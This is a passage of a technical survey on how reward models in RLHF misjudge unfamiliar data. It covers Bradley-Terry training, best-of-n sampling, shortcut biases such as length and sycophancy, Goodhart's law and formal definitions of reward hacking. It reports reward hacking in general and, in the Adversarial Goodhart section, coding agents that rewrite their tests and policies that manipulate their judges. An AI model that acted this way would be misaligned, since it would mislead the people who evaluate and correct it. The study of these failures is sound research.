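# Reward Models on New Data: Biased Scores, Reward Hacking and Remedies

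## What a reward model learns and how it meets new data

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, a single number that should be higher when people would like the response better. Companies that build language models use reward models in place of human judges, who are slow and expensive. The reward model learns from preference data, which are records of which of two responses to the same prompt a person (or a stand-in for a person) preferred. These records are a fixed set of choices that particular people made, at a particular time, about the output of particular systems. Developers then apply the reward model to other prompts and responses, where its scores can diverge from people's preferences. If they also train a language model to produce high-scoring responses, the training tends to find responses that the reward model scores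 too highly.

### From comparisons to scores

The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used it for InstructGPT, an early system of this kind. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained its GPT-3 language model to imitate those answers. The contractors also ranked four to nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts. Every pair in a ranking counted as one comparison, so a ranking of nine gave 36. OpenAI then took the imitating model, removed the last layer, which predicts words, and trained the rest to output a score that matched the comparisons. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to adjust the language model so that its responses scored higher.

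The contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, so even a model that perfectly predicted the average contractor's choices would contradict many of the individual labels. Human comparisons also cost money, and many developers now use a language model to judge responses instead. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how the developer gives an existing model a prompt, two responses and instructions for judging them, then records the model's judgment as the label.

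A statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects the choices to the scores. It assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the probability of someone preferring y₁ to y₂ is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Two responses with equal rewards split the choices evenly. A lead of one point gives the better response 73% of the choices, and a lead of three points gives it 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the average of the following loss, taken over the preference data, as small as possible:

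loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

Here y⁺ is the response the person preferred and y⁻ the one they rejected. The loss is 0.31 if the model scores y⁺ one point higher than y⁻, and 1.31 if it scores y⁺ one point lower. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences, and warns that comparisons don't fully determine the scores where the data are sparse. If every rejected response in the data is obviously bad, the model may learn about formatting or blunt refusals but very little about subtle truthfulness.

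Only a difference between two scores enters the loss, and both scores belong to the same prompt. Add any number C(x) to the scores of all responses to prompt x, and it cancels:

[r(x, y₁) + C(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + C(x)] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

So the data determine the scores only up to a constant for each prompt. A poem that scores 4 is not necessarily better than an answer about taxes that scores 1. In practice the constants probably don't vary wildly between prompts, because the same network weights produce every score, but the loss does not constrain them.

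Researchers therefore set the zero point by convention. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, shifted each reward model's scores so that responses from the language model before optimization averaged zero. This single shift makes the averages of two reward models comparable but does not remove the separate constant for each prompt, C(x). Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that these constants are a problem when combining several models, because the lowest or median score means nothing if each model has its own C(x). They add a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each training pair, which pulls the scores for every prompt toward zero.

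### Four uses of the scores

The simplest use is to draw several responses and keep the one with the highest score. With n draws this is best-of-n sampling. It leaves the language model itself unchanged but alters which responses come out. A policy, in the vocabulary of the field, is a system that produces responses, described by the probability π(y | x) it gives each one. The language model before optimization is the base policy, π₀, and best-of-n turns it into a new policy that gives more probability to high-scoring responses. KL divergence measures the size of the change:

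KL(π ‖ π₀) = the average, over responses y drawn from π, of log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)].

The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. For best-of-n it is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. At 1.8 nats, the responses that best-of-n returns are, in geometric mean, about six times as probable under best-of-n as under the base policy. At 5.9 nats, they are nearly 370 times as probable.

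The formula can be derived from ranks. Suppose no response is common enough to appear twice among the draws, and let u be the fraction of the base policy's responses that a given response outscores. Under the base policy, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the highest-scoring of n draws, u has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is also the ratio of the new probability to the old. The average of log u under that density is −1/n, so the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) is log n − (n − 1)/n.

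Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this value is only an upper bound, although many papers had taken it as exact. Their counterexample has two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. At most, best-of-n returns the better output every time, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. They also showed that the bound is nearly tight when n² times the probability of the most likely response is far below 1. Long free-form answers usually meet that condition, unlike yes-or-no answers.

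Reinforcement learning is the second use. It changes the language model's own weights, and developers commonly have it maximize

the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where the positive number β sets how heavily departure from the base policy counts against the score. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the policy that maximizes this exactly: π(y | x) is proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). The constant C(x) multiplies the weight of every response to a prompt by the same factor and so drops out again. The value of β matters a great deal. At β = 1 a one-point lead multiplies a response's odds against its rival by 2.7, and at β = 0.1 by about 22,000.

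Rafailov and colleagues defend the penalty by arguing that it keeps the policy near responses on which the reward model is accurate. Eisenstein and colleagues are less sure. They argue that the penalty does not correct errors in the reward model, and that staying close to π₀ does not guarantee staying close to the training data, because the preference data often did not come from the base policy.

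Developers also use a reward model's scores to label new data, either to filter training sets or to mark which of two new responses is preferred so that the policy can learn from the pair. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on one public dataset and had it label responses to prompts from another, in repeated rounds. When a reward model picks the preferred response, its mistakes enter the next training set as if they were human choices.

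The last use of reward models is to compare systems. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) argues that reward models, which are used to improve systems, do the same job as automatic evaluation metrics, which are used to assess them, and that the two research communities mostly ignore each other. *DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ranked 18 leading language models with the help of a reward model trained on more than five million human comparisons. Rankings from its scores alone correlated at about 0.85 to 0.87 with the public leaderboards of Arena, a site where users vote between competing answers. With a smaller public reward model in its place, the correlation fell to 0.51 for coding, 0.54 for mathematics and 0.25 for other specialist questions. The comparison favors the first reward model, since Arena built it and also runs the leaderboards. But both models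 scored the same answers, so changing the scorer was enough to reorder the systems.

### Three ways for data to be new

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it now has to handle. For preference data it helps to write out the probability of a single record, as Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, do:

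P(x) · π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x) · P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x).

Any of these factors can change. Prompt shift is a change in P(x), the mix of requests. Lin and colleagues produced it by training a reward model on summaries of Reddit posts and testing it on summaries of news articles. Response shift is a change in π, the source of the answers. To produce it, they kept the original prompts and generated new answers with a different language model. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) had already measured accuracy under shifts in the prompt, in the response, and in both together, as usually happens in real deployments.

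Good results on familiar data are a weak guide to results on new data. Lin and colleagues compared ordinary reward models with the implicit scores from direct preference optimization, a method that trains a policy on preference comparisons without a separate reward model. The two did about equally well on held-out data from the training source, where the ordinary model was ahead in 52% of experiments, but the ordinary model was ahead in more than 90% of experiments on data from other sources.

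The last factor changes when people's preferences change. The old label can then be wrong even if the prompt and both answers are word for word the same as in the training data, so checking only whether new prompts and responses resemble the old ones will miss the change. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, represent this with a Bradley–Terry model whose rewards depend on time, and give recent comparisons more weight than old ones. They tested the idea on simulated drift, so their results do not show how fast real preferences change.

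### Shift that optimization causes

Suppose a company uses a reward model to score an archive of answers from a new group of customers. The scores may be off, but nobody chose the answers for their scores. The company can have people judge a random sample, estimate the error and expect the estimate to hold for the rest of the archive. But if the company optimizes a policy against the reward model, an estimate made beforehand may not apply afterward, because optimization changes the responses in whatever direction raises the score. Ackermann and colleagues show that even unlimited comparisons of the base policy's responses may not help, because the reward model that best fits those responses is in general no longer the best fit once the policy has changed.

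The true reward is the quantity the designers want to be high, which they usually cannot observe directly. The proxy reward is the measurable stand-in they optimize instead, in this case the reward model's score. Score bias is a systematic gap between the score and the true reward on some kind of data. The gap does harm when it favors some responses to a prompt over others; if it is equal for all of them, it does not affect the choice among them.

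Even random errors in the score become a problem when outputs are selected for high scores. Gao and colleagues work through a simple case in which the score equals the true reward plus independent noise. If the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance, each extra point of score brings on average half a point of true reward. Optimization should then still raise the true reward, but in their experiments the true reward eventually fell, so this kind of noise cannot be the whole explanation.

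Overoptimization is the stage at which the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. Reward hacking is gaining proxy reward through behavior that earns little true reward, such as padding answers because the reward model favors length. In the formal literature, two reward functions are a hackable pair if some policy change raises one and lowers the other. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe how overoptimization leads to reward hacking. Early in training, they write, a high score goes with real quality, but strong optimization later pushes the policy toward responses that were rare in the reward model's training data, where superficial features dominate the score.

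In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) asked for a reward model that stays accurate "on states the agent has never visited". Such a model would guide an agent toward good outcomes it had not yet tried and away from bad ones before it reached them. They knew of no principled solution, but suggested detecting unfamiliar inputs and passing them to a person, or widening the training data. They also pointed to Atari-playing agents that had learned to exploit a frozen reward model.

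### Standing in for the true reward

To see overoptimization, a researcher has to measure the true reward throughout a run. With human judges, that takes a great many labels, because the differences are small and each point in the run needs its own measurement. Gao and colleagues instead treated the scores of a large "gold" reward model, the six-billion-parameter model from InstructGPT, as the true reward. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then optimized policies against the smaller models and ran the gold model on the resulting responses to get their "true" reward.

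Ackermann and colleagues argue that such experiments are worth taking seriously because a small model imitating a large one resembles a large reward model imitating people, who are more complicated still. The analogy is imperfect. The gold model in the 2022 experiments always chose the response it scored higher, whereas InstructGPT's contractors disagreed on about a quarter of comparisons. The gold and proxy models also shared the GPT-3 architecture, which presumably made the gold model easier to imitate than a person would be.

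Eisenstein and colleagues instead trained both their small reward models and their large evaluator on human labels. Because all of these models learned from the same data, they could share an error that the evaluator would miss. The team therefore also used PaLM 2, a separate language model that had not been trained on the preference data, to compare the optimized policy's responses with those of the base policy.

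## Why scores become biased on data unlike the training set

A reward model can rank its training pairs almost perfectly and still misjudge new responses badly. It may be too simple to match people's judgments everywhere. The comparisons may fit several different models equally well, so they can't determine which is right. The model may have learned to rely on length or tone, which accompanied good answers in the training data but may not elsewhere. Picking the response with the highest score also tends to favor responses whose scores are too high. These causes usually act together, but more data of the same kind fixes only some of them.

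### A model too simple for the true reward

Suppose that the true reward of an answer depends only on its length L, in hundreds of words, and equals 4L − L²/2. Answers improve with length up to L = 4, where the reward is 8. After that they get worse, and at L = 8 the reward is down to zero. The base policy writes answers of length 1, 2 and 3, with true rewards of 3.5, 6 and 7.5. Fitting a straight line to those three points by least squares gives

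score = 5/3 + 2L.

The line is off by at most about a third of a point on the training answers, and it ranks every pair of them correctly. But at L = 7 it predicts a reward of about 15.7, when the true reward is 3.5.

More answers of the same three lengths, in the same proportions, would not change the line. A real reward model learns from comparisons, but this barely changes the slope, which is about 1.93 instead of 2 for a straight line fitted to unlimited Bradley–Terry choices among these lengths. Answers of different lengths can change the line much more. At lengths 5, 6 and 7, the true rewards are 7.5, 6 and 3.5. The best-fitting line for these points has a slope of −2, so it penalizes extra length, whereas the line for the short answers rewards it.

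The straight line is a misspecified model, meaning that no member of its family matches the true reward exactly. Ackermann and colleagues give the general argument. They assume that the human reward lies outside the family of functions the reward model can represent. Let θ° be the parameters that minimize the expected loss on the base policy's responses, and let θ* be the parameters that minimize it on the responses of a later policy π. As the comparisons of base-policy responses pile up, training brings the reward model to θ°. Reinforcement learning, however, is now adjusting π, and for that it needs scores that are accurate on π's responses. There, by the definition of θ*,

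loss on π's responses at θ° ≥ loss on π's responses at θ*.

The two sides are sure to be equal only at the start, when π is still the base policy. After that, the reward model's parameter estimates are generally inconsistent, meaning that they settle on the wrong values even with unlimited comparisons. Training may therefore never produce the best available policy, however long it runs.

The inequality alone proves little, since θ* is the best fit by definition. The gap comes from misspecification. If the family contained the true reward and people chose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, the true parameters would minimize the loss on both sets of responses. Training on unlimited comparisons from the base policy would then recover them, because a language model gives every possible response at least some probability. The argument also doesn't show how large the gap is. For finite data, Ackermann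 and colleagues bound the harm by what amounts to the sum of two gaps: how much worse the old fit does on the new responses, and how much worse the new fit does on the old ones. Neither gap shrinks as comparisons accumulate, but the harm could still be small, because the sum is only an upper bound.

A two-dimensional toy problem illustrates the mechanism. The policy picks a point in a square, the true reward is a bumpy surface over the square, and the reward model is a neural network with one hidden layer of four units. At first the reward model accurately ranks pairs of the policy's points. As the policy moves, this accuracy drops quickly, and the true reward rises and then falls. Reweighting the old comparisons to resemble the new points restores the accuracy.

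The toy model has only four units, and a reward model with billions of parameters can fit a much wider range of functions. The toy problem therefore does not show that large reward models give equally biased scores.

 Size does not remove every source of misspecification, though. If annotators want different things, no single score can reproduce all of their choices.

### Several models that fit equally well

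A parabola would have solved the length example, because three points determine it and it would then be right at every length. Still richer families have a different problem, which researchers call underspecification. Adding (L − 1)(L − 2)(L − 3)/10 to the true reward gives a curve that is exactly right on every training answer, because the extra term is zero at lengths 1, 2 and 3, but 12 points too high at L = 7. Subtracting the term instead gives a curve that is 12 points too low there. No number of comparisons among the three training lengths can distinguish these curves, so which one the model learns depends on incidental details of training, such as the network's random starting weights.

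Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much the random seed affects a reward model. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Models of the same size differed only in the seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. For each of three tasks, they then trained five reward models from each language model, again changing only the seed, which gave 25 reward models per size. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, continuing a dialogue helpfully, and summarizing news articles without adding false claims.

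On held-out data from the training source, the 25 models had similar accuracy. At the largest size, their accuracy averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries (standard deviation 0.8 percentage points), 69.2% on dialogue (0.6) and 91.3% on news (0.5). The standard deviation was at most 1.2 points across all tasks and sizes.

The models diverged when the team used them to select responses. For the largest Reddit models, this is how often two of them picked the same summary from the same candidates:

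| Candidates | Same pretraining run | Different pretraining runs | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86% | 78% | 50% |
| 16 | 57% | 40% | 6% |
| 64 | 43% | 26% | 2% |

Counting how often models agree probably overstates the problem, since two models may pick different summaries of nearly equal quality, so comparing their scores is more informative. Choosing the best of 64 summaries instead of drawing one raised the selecting model's own score by 2.21 points, but raised the scores given by models from other pretraining runs by only 1.68 points. About a quarter of the apparent gain was therefore specific to the selecting model, and the gap was no smaller for the largest models than for the smallest. The real overstatement could be larger, because this comparison misses any error that all 25 models share.

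Every 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the team drew five summaries per prompt from the current policy and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The rank correlation fell as training went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak, and it was substantially lower for reward models from different pretraining runs than for those from the same run.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that two reward models can agree on the ranking of every pair and still lead to different policies. Suppose one model gives three responses scores of 0, 1 and 2, and another gives them 0, 1 and 10. Best-of-n picks the same response under both models because it uses only the order. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of β = 1 multiplies the odds of the third response against the second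 by 2.7 under the first model and by about 8,100 under the second.

### Shortcuts that stop working

A preference label records which response won but not why, as *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) notes. The reward model can therefore use any feature that helps predict the winner. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* uses the term "shortcut" for features that correlate with the labels but don't reflect what the designers wanted, such as verbosity, an agreeable tone or sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user).

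Relying on a shortcut can be the statistically correct choice on the training data. Suppose a reward model detects an answer's quality only imperfectly, as the true quality plus noise. Length also equals quality plus noise, because people who know more about a question tend to write more. If quality and the two noises are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1, the best estimate of quality is

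(detected quality + length) / 3.

The reward model gives length as much weight as the direct reading of quality, and more answers from the same source would only confirm that weighting. If a policy then pads an answer by three units of length without adding information, the answer's score rises by a full point even though its quality is unchanged.

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, worked out when such weights arise in a linear model. They studied direct preference optimization, which in their setting has the same logistic loss as a reward model. Let Δq be the amount by which the preferred response exceeds the rejected one in quality, and Δℓ the amount by which it exceeds it in length. With one feature of each kind and small differences in score, their solution gives length a weight proportional to

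E[Δq²] · E[Δℓ] − E[Δq · Δℓ] · E[Δq],

where E denotes the average over the training pairs. Length can gain weight because preferred responses are longer on average, or because length and quality vary together. The weight is zero only if preferred responses are longer by exactly as much as their better quality predicts.

That exception matters, though Moya and colleagues treat it as a coincidence. They assume that people ignore length when quality is equal. If people also chose exactly as the Bradley–Terry model describes, and the reward model could measure quality perfectly, logistic regression on unlimited data would give length no weight. So the shortcut can persist with unlimited data only if at least one of these conditions fails. Annotators may like length for its own sake, or the reward model may measure quality imperfectly, as in the padding example. Both seem likely in practice.

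When a model gives weight to a shortcut, it makes errors on new data, which Moya and colleagues split into two parts. The first comes from estimating the weights on a finite sample and shrinks as the sample grows. The second comes from the change in the shortcut's statistics between training and use, so more data from the training source does not reduce it.

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) isolates the effect in an experiment. In the training data, the phrase "Yes, you are right" appears with correct answers more often than it would by chance. The test data vary the strength of this correlation, and an ordinary reward model was highly sensitive to the change.

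Strong reward models still rely on shortcuts such as answer length, though the bias is not always in the expected direction. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five models, including the one that then led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. For each school mathematics question, they generated a short correct answer, a wrong answer of similar length and a correct answer padded to nearly three times the length. The oldest model favored the padded answers. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

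The same models were biased against hedging, and their accuracy dropped by 22.6% on average when the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure". They were also biased toward the user's opinion. When the user made a wrong suggestion on a question that a model otherwise got right, the model scored the wrong answer higher between 24% and 63% of the time. Fein and colleagues found a weaker sensitivity to the writing styles of particular language models, with correlations averaging about 0.1. These tests mostly use questions with known answers, so they provide less evidence about advice or creative writing. *SteerRM* (2026) reports that many reward models score near chance on the hard part of RM-Bench, a benchmark that controls for style.

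Replacing human annotators with a model that follows written principles does not necessarily prevent bias. *From Constitutions to Control* fits a reward model to preferences that the language model Gemma expressed when guided by Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The fitted model gave sycophancy a positive weight, although the constitution discourages it.

Optimization can turn a slight tendency in the data into a strong one. In the Reddit data that Eisenstein and colleagues used, preferred summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones, and after reinforcement learning the model's summaries were twice as long. In the dialogue task, the share of answers containing lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly half for several of the trained policies. Lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so a simple correlation with the labels cannot explain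 the rise. The reward models may have extrapolated from a subtler pattern.

Shortcuts also correlate with one another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model against a leading reward model, with and without a length penalty. The penalty shortened responses as intended, but the language model also began to express more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels.

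### Selecting a response also selects an error

How much random errors inflate the winning score depends on their variance. If the score S is the true reward X plus independent noise Z, and X and Z are both normally distributed, Gao and colleagues show that

E[X | S = s] = E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / [Var(X) + Var(Z)].

The fraction at the end is the share of the variance in scores that comes from the true reward. It is also the slope of a regression of X on S, since their covariance is Var(X). When a response scores well above the average, its expected true reward is therefore above average by only that fraction of the gap in scores. The formula also holds approximately when the noise is not normal but stays within a very narrow range.

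Suppose the true reward and the noise both have mean 0, with variances of 1 and 0.5. The largest of 16 draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The standard deviation of the scores is √1.5, so the response that best-of-16 selects has an average score of about 2.16. Its average true reward is 2.16/1.5, or 1.44. The remaining 0.72 is noise, which averages zero over all responses.

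On new data where the noise variance is 2, the model's average winning score rises to 3.06, but the average true reward drops to 1.02. Someone who watched only the scores would think the results had improved. Multiplying the new score by the old data's shrinkage factor of two-thirds gives 2.04, which is still twice the true reward. This kind of noise may well grow on unfamiliar responses, and one sign of this is the disagreement that Eisenstein and colleagues found between models with different seeds.

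If the noise is not normal, the true reward need not keep rising with the score. For example, a score might be exactly right except that it gives ten extra points to one response in a thousand, at random. Best-of-100 sampling rarely draws such a response, and the average true reward of its selections is about 2.27. Best-of-1,000 draws at least one 63% of the time and almost always selects one when it does, so the average falls to about 1.37. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that heavy optimization of the proxy can be useless for the true goal or actively harmful to it, depending on the tail of the error's distribution, meaning how common very large errors are.

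### Goodhart's law and the value of more data

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down when someone uses it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four forms of the effect, and Gao and colleagues apply them to reward models.

Regressional Goodhart occurs when selecting for a high score selects for noise as well as true reward. Manheim and Garrabrant write that nobody can avoid it with an inexact measure, while *Embedded Agency* (2019) says it is apparently the easiest form to beat, by using Bayes' rule. The two claims are compatible because Bayes' rule corrects the estimate without necessarily changing which response wins. In the example, it lowers the winning score from 3.06 to 1.02, but dividing all 16 scores by three leaves the same winner, whose expected true reward is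 still 1.02. The correction changes the choice only if some scores are noisier than others. For example, a response that scores 3 with a noise variance of 2 has an expected true reward of 1, so it should lose to a response that scores 2 with a noise variance of 0.5, whose expected true reward is 1.33.

In extremal Goodhart, optimization reaches responses for which the old relation between score and true reward no longer holds. The misspecified line is an example, and Manheim and Garrabrant describe nearly the same case, a low-degree polynomial that fits well only over the range of the observations. They also include relations learned from too few observations, so underspecification is another example. Gao and colleagues expect that extremal Goodhart mainly caused the eventual fall in true reward in their experiments, though they did not isolate it.

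Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal. Padding an answer is an example if length and quality are correlated only because informative answers tend to be long. Gao and colleagues use length to illustrate both causal and extremal Goodhart, and the resulting long answers look alike. A developer could distinguish the two by padding answers within the range of lengths in the training data. The fault is causal if the score rises within that range, and extremal if the score goes wrong only beyond it.

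Adversarial Goodhart involves an agent that exploits the measure for its own goals. The causes above don't require such an agent, and Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to exploit a measure this way. More recent systems have made it a practical concern. Wang and colleagues describe coding agents that rewrite the tests they are supposed to pass and policies that manipulate the model judging them. The boundary between adversarial Goodhart and the other causes is unclear, because Manheim and Garrabrant also include cases in which an incentive leads an agent to exploit the measure. Reinforcement learning against a reward model could be such a case, depending on whether the policy counts as an agent.

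| Cause | Form | Would more data from the same source cure it? | What data would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model too simple | Extremal | No | Comparisons of the new responses |
| Several models fit | Extremal | Only if the data include the rare responses that separate the models | Comparisons of the new responses |
| Shortcut | Causal | No | Pairs in which the shortcut and quality come apart |
| Selection of noise | Regressional | In part | More comparisons, to reduce estimation error |
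| Policy exploiting the evaluator | Adversarial | No | No fixed dataset is enough |

The "rare responses" in the table can include a kind of answer that makes up only one in a million of the base policy's responses. A training set of 100,000 pairs will probably contain none of it, though an optimized policy may produce it constantly. For the selection of noise, more comparisons remove only the error that comes from a limited sample. Error remains if the reward model cannot detect something that matters to people, such as whether a cited fact is true.

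Gao and colleagues found that training a 12-million-parameter reward model on more comparisons gave higher true reward and less overoptimization. Models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Using four times as many distinct comparisons improved results substantially, but going through the same comparisons four times did not. However, the gold reward model both labeled the comparisons and measured the true reward, so any shortcut in its judgments counted as true reward. The experiment therefore could not show whether more human labels would remove the shortcuts that people's choices put into the data.

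Choosing the right data requires knowing which cause is responsible, which is difficult outside constructed examples. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) tests reward models on preference datasets they were not trained on. The datasets differ in their prompts, the source and length of the responses, the annotators' instructions, and how often the preferred response is the longer one. Accuracy falls, but because all of these change together, the results do not show which of them is responsible.

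## Deciding whether a proxy is safe to optimize

A reward model with biased scores can still be safe to optimize, as long as no change of policy raises the score while lowering the true reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) shows that almost no proxy meets this condition if the policy is free to vary, because the proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or score them all equally. A learned reward model is unlikely to meet this requirement, but failing it shows only that a harmful change of policy exists. That change may reduce true reward very little, and an optimizer may never make it.

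### Policies as points, rewards as directions

Skalse and colleagues use the standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state s, the policy picks an action a, and the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends on s and a. The step earns a reward R(s, a). Rewards t steps ahead count for γᵗ as much as immediate ones, where the discount γ is a number between 0 and 1. A policy's visit counts record how often it takes each action in each state:

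F(s, a) is the sum of γᵗ over all steps t at which the policy takes action a in state s, averaged over runs of the policy.

The policy's value J(π) is its expected total reward, which is

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a), summed over all states and actions.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) note in *Correlated Proxies* that RLHF usually treats a whole response as a single action. The prompt is then the state, there is only one step, and the visit count of a response is P(x) · π(y | x), the probability that prompt x comes up and the policy answers it with y.

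Value is linear in the visit counts, so a policy whose counts lie halfway between those of two others also has a value halfway between theirs. We can therefore picture each policy as a point in space and each reward function as a direction in which value rises. Over several steps, value is not linear in the action probabilities. For example, a robot in a hallway that flips a coin once, then keeps going left or right, will reach one end. If it instead flips a coin at every step, which averages the action probabilities of always going left and always going right, it will mostly wander around the middle.

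A proxy and a true reward are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π).

Two reward functions are unhackable if no change of policy raises the value of one while lowering the value of the other. Skalse and colleagues set aside two uninteresting cases. In one, the functions are equivalent, meaning they rank the policies in the same order. In the other, one of the functions is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same value.

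The paper also defines one reward function as a simplification of another if it turns at least one of the other's strict preferences between policies into a tie, keeps every existing tie, and reverses no preference. Designers might hope that a reward model is a simplification of what people want, missing some distinctions but never ranking a worse policy above a better one.

### The cleaning robot

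Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The robot chooses which rooms to clean, which gives eight possible policies, and its reward is the sum of the points for the rooms it cleans. Suppose the true reward is one point per room, written (1, 1, 1).

If the designer forgets the kitchen, the proxy is (1, 1, 0), which is unhackable. To raise it, the robot must clean at least one more of the attic and bedroom, which adds at least one point of true reward. Skipping the kitchen loses at most one point, so the true reward cannot fall. If the designer also forgets the bedroom, the proxy is (1, 0, 0), which is hackable. Cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen on the proxy (1 to 0) but lower on the true reward (1 to 2).

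A proxy that ignores differences in importance can also be safe or unsafe. If the true reward is (1, 1.5, 2) and the proxy counts all rooms equally, the pair is unhackable, because any two rooms are worth more than any one. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the pair becomes hackable, because the proxy ranks the attic and bedroom (truly worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone. Skalse and colleagues found no simpler way to tell safe omissions from unsafe ones than comparing every set of rooms with every other.

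The proxy (1, 1, 0) is safe only because the robot acts deterministically. Suppose the robot can act at random, and it always cleans the kitchen but cleans the attic only 90% of the time. Its proxy reward is 0.9 and its true reward is 1.9. If it switches to always cleaning only the attic, the proxy reward rises to 1 and the true reward falls to 1.

### Correct rankings are not enough

The same thing can happen with a reward model that ranks every pair correctly. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses with true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and the reward model scores them 0, 1.8 and 2.

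| Policy | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Third response 70% of the time, first response 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Always the second response | 1.8 | 1.0 |

Moving from the first policy to the second raises the score by 0.4 and lowers the true reward by 0.4, even though the reward model's pairwise accuracy is 100%. The error is in the size of the gaps between scores, because the mediocre response scores almost as high as the best one. If people choose as the Bradley–Terry model describes, they prefer the second response to the first 73% of the time, while the scores imply 86%. Pairwise accuracy can't reveal this error, but comparing predicted with actual percentages would.

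The example can occur without distribution shift. The developers might have trained and tested the reward model on exactly these three responses, and too little data or too simple a model could still have left the middle score wrong. The example also works with a deterministic policy. If ten equally common prompts each have the same three rewards and scores, a policy that gives the third response to seven of them and the first response to the other three has the same averages as the 70/30 policy.

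Best-of-n would not make this move. If the scores rank all responses correctly, the highest-scoring draw is also the best one, so best-of-n can only help. Under the same condition, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is also harmless if it reaches its exact optimum, because that shifts probability toward higher-scoring, and therefore better, responses.

But a real policy can't always choose its responses so freely. Suppose the language model can attempt an ambitious answer, which turns out excellent 70% of the time and worthless 30% of the time, or a cautious one, which is always mediocre. It can choose which to attempt but not whether the attempt succeeds. Its only options are then the two policies in the table and mixtures of them, and training on the score will teach it to be cautious. So correct rankings protect the true reward only if the optimizer can adjust the probability of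 each response separately.

### When the policy can vary freely

The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues covers any set of policies that contains an open set. Roughly, the set must include some policy and every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to that policy's. On such a set, two non-trivial reward functions are unhackable only if they are equivalent.

The proof treats rewards as directions. Two flat surfaces pass through any policy in the open set, one containing policies with the same true value and the other containing policies with the same proxy value. If the surfaces differ, they cross, and a wedge between them contains policies with a higher proxy value and a lower true value than the original policy. The open set extends in every direction around that policy, so it includes part of the wedge. To avoid hacking, the surfaces must coincide, and both rewards must rise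 on the same side. Because value is linear in visit counts, agreement within the open set then extends to all policies.

When the policy writes one response per prompt, this condition takes a simple form. For every prompt that can occur, the score must be

score(x, y) = k · r(x, y) + C(x),

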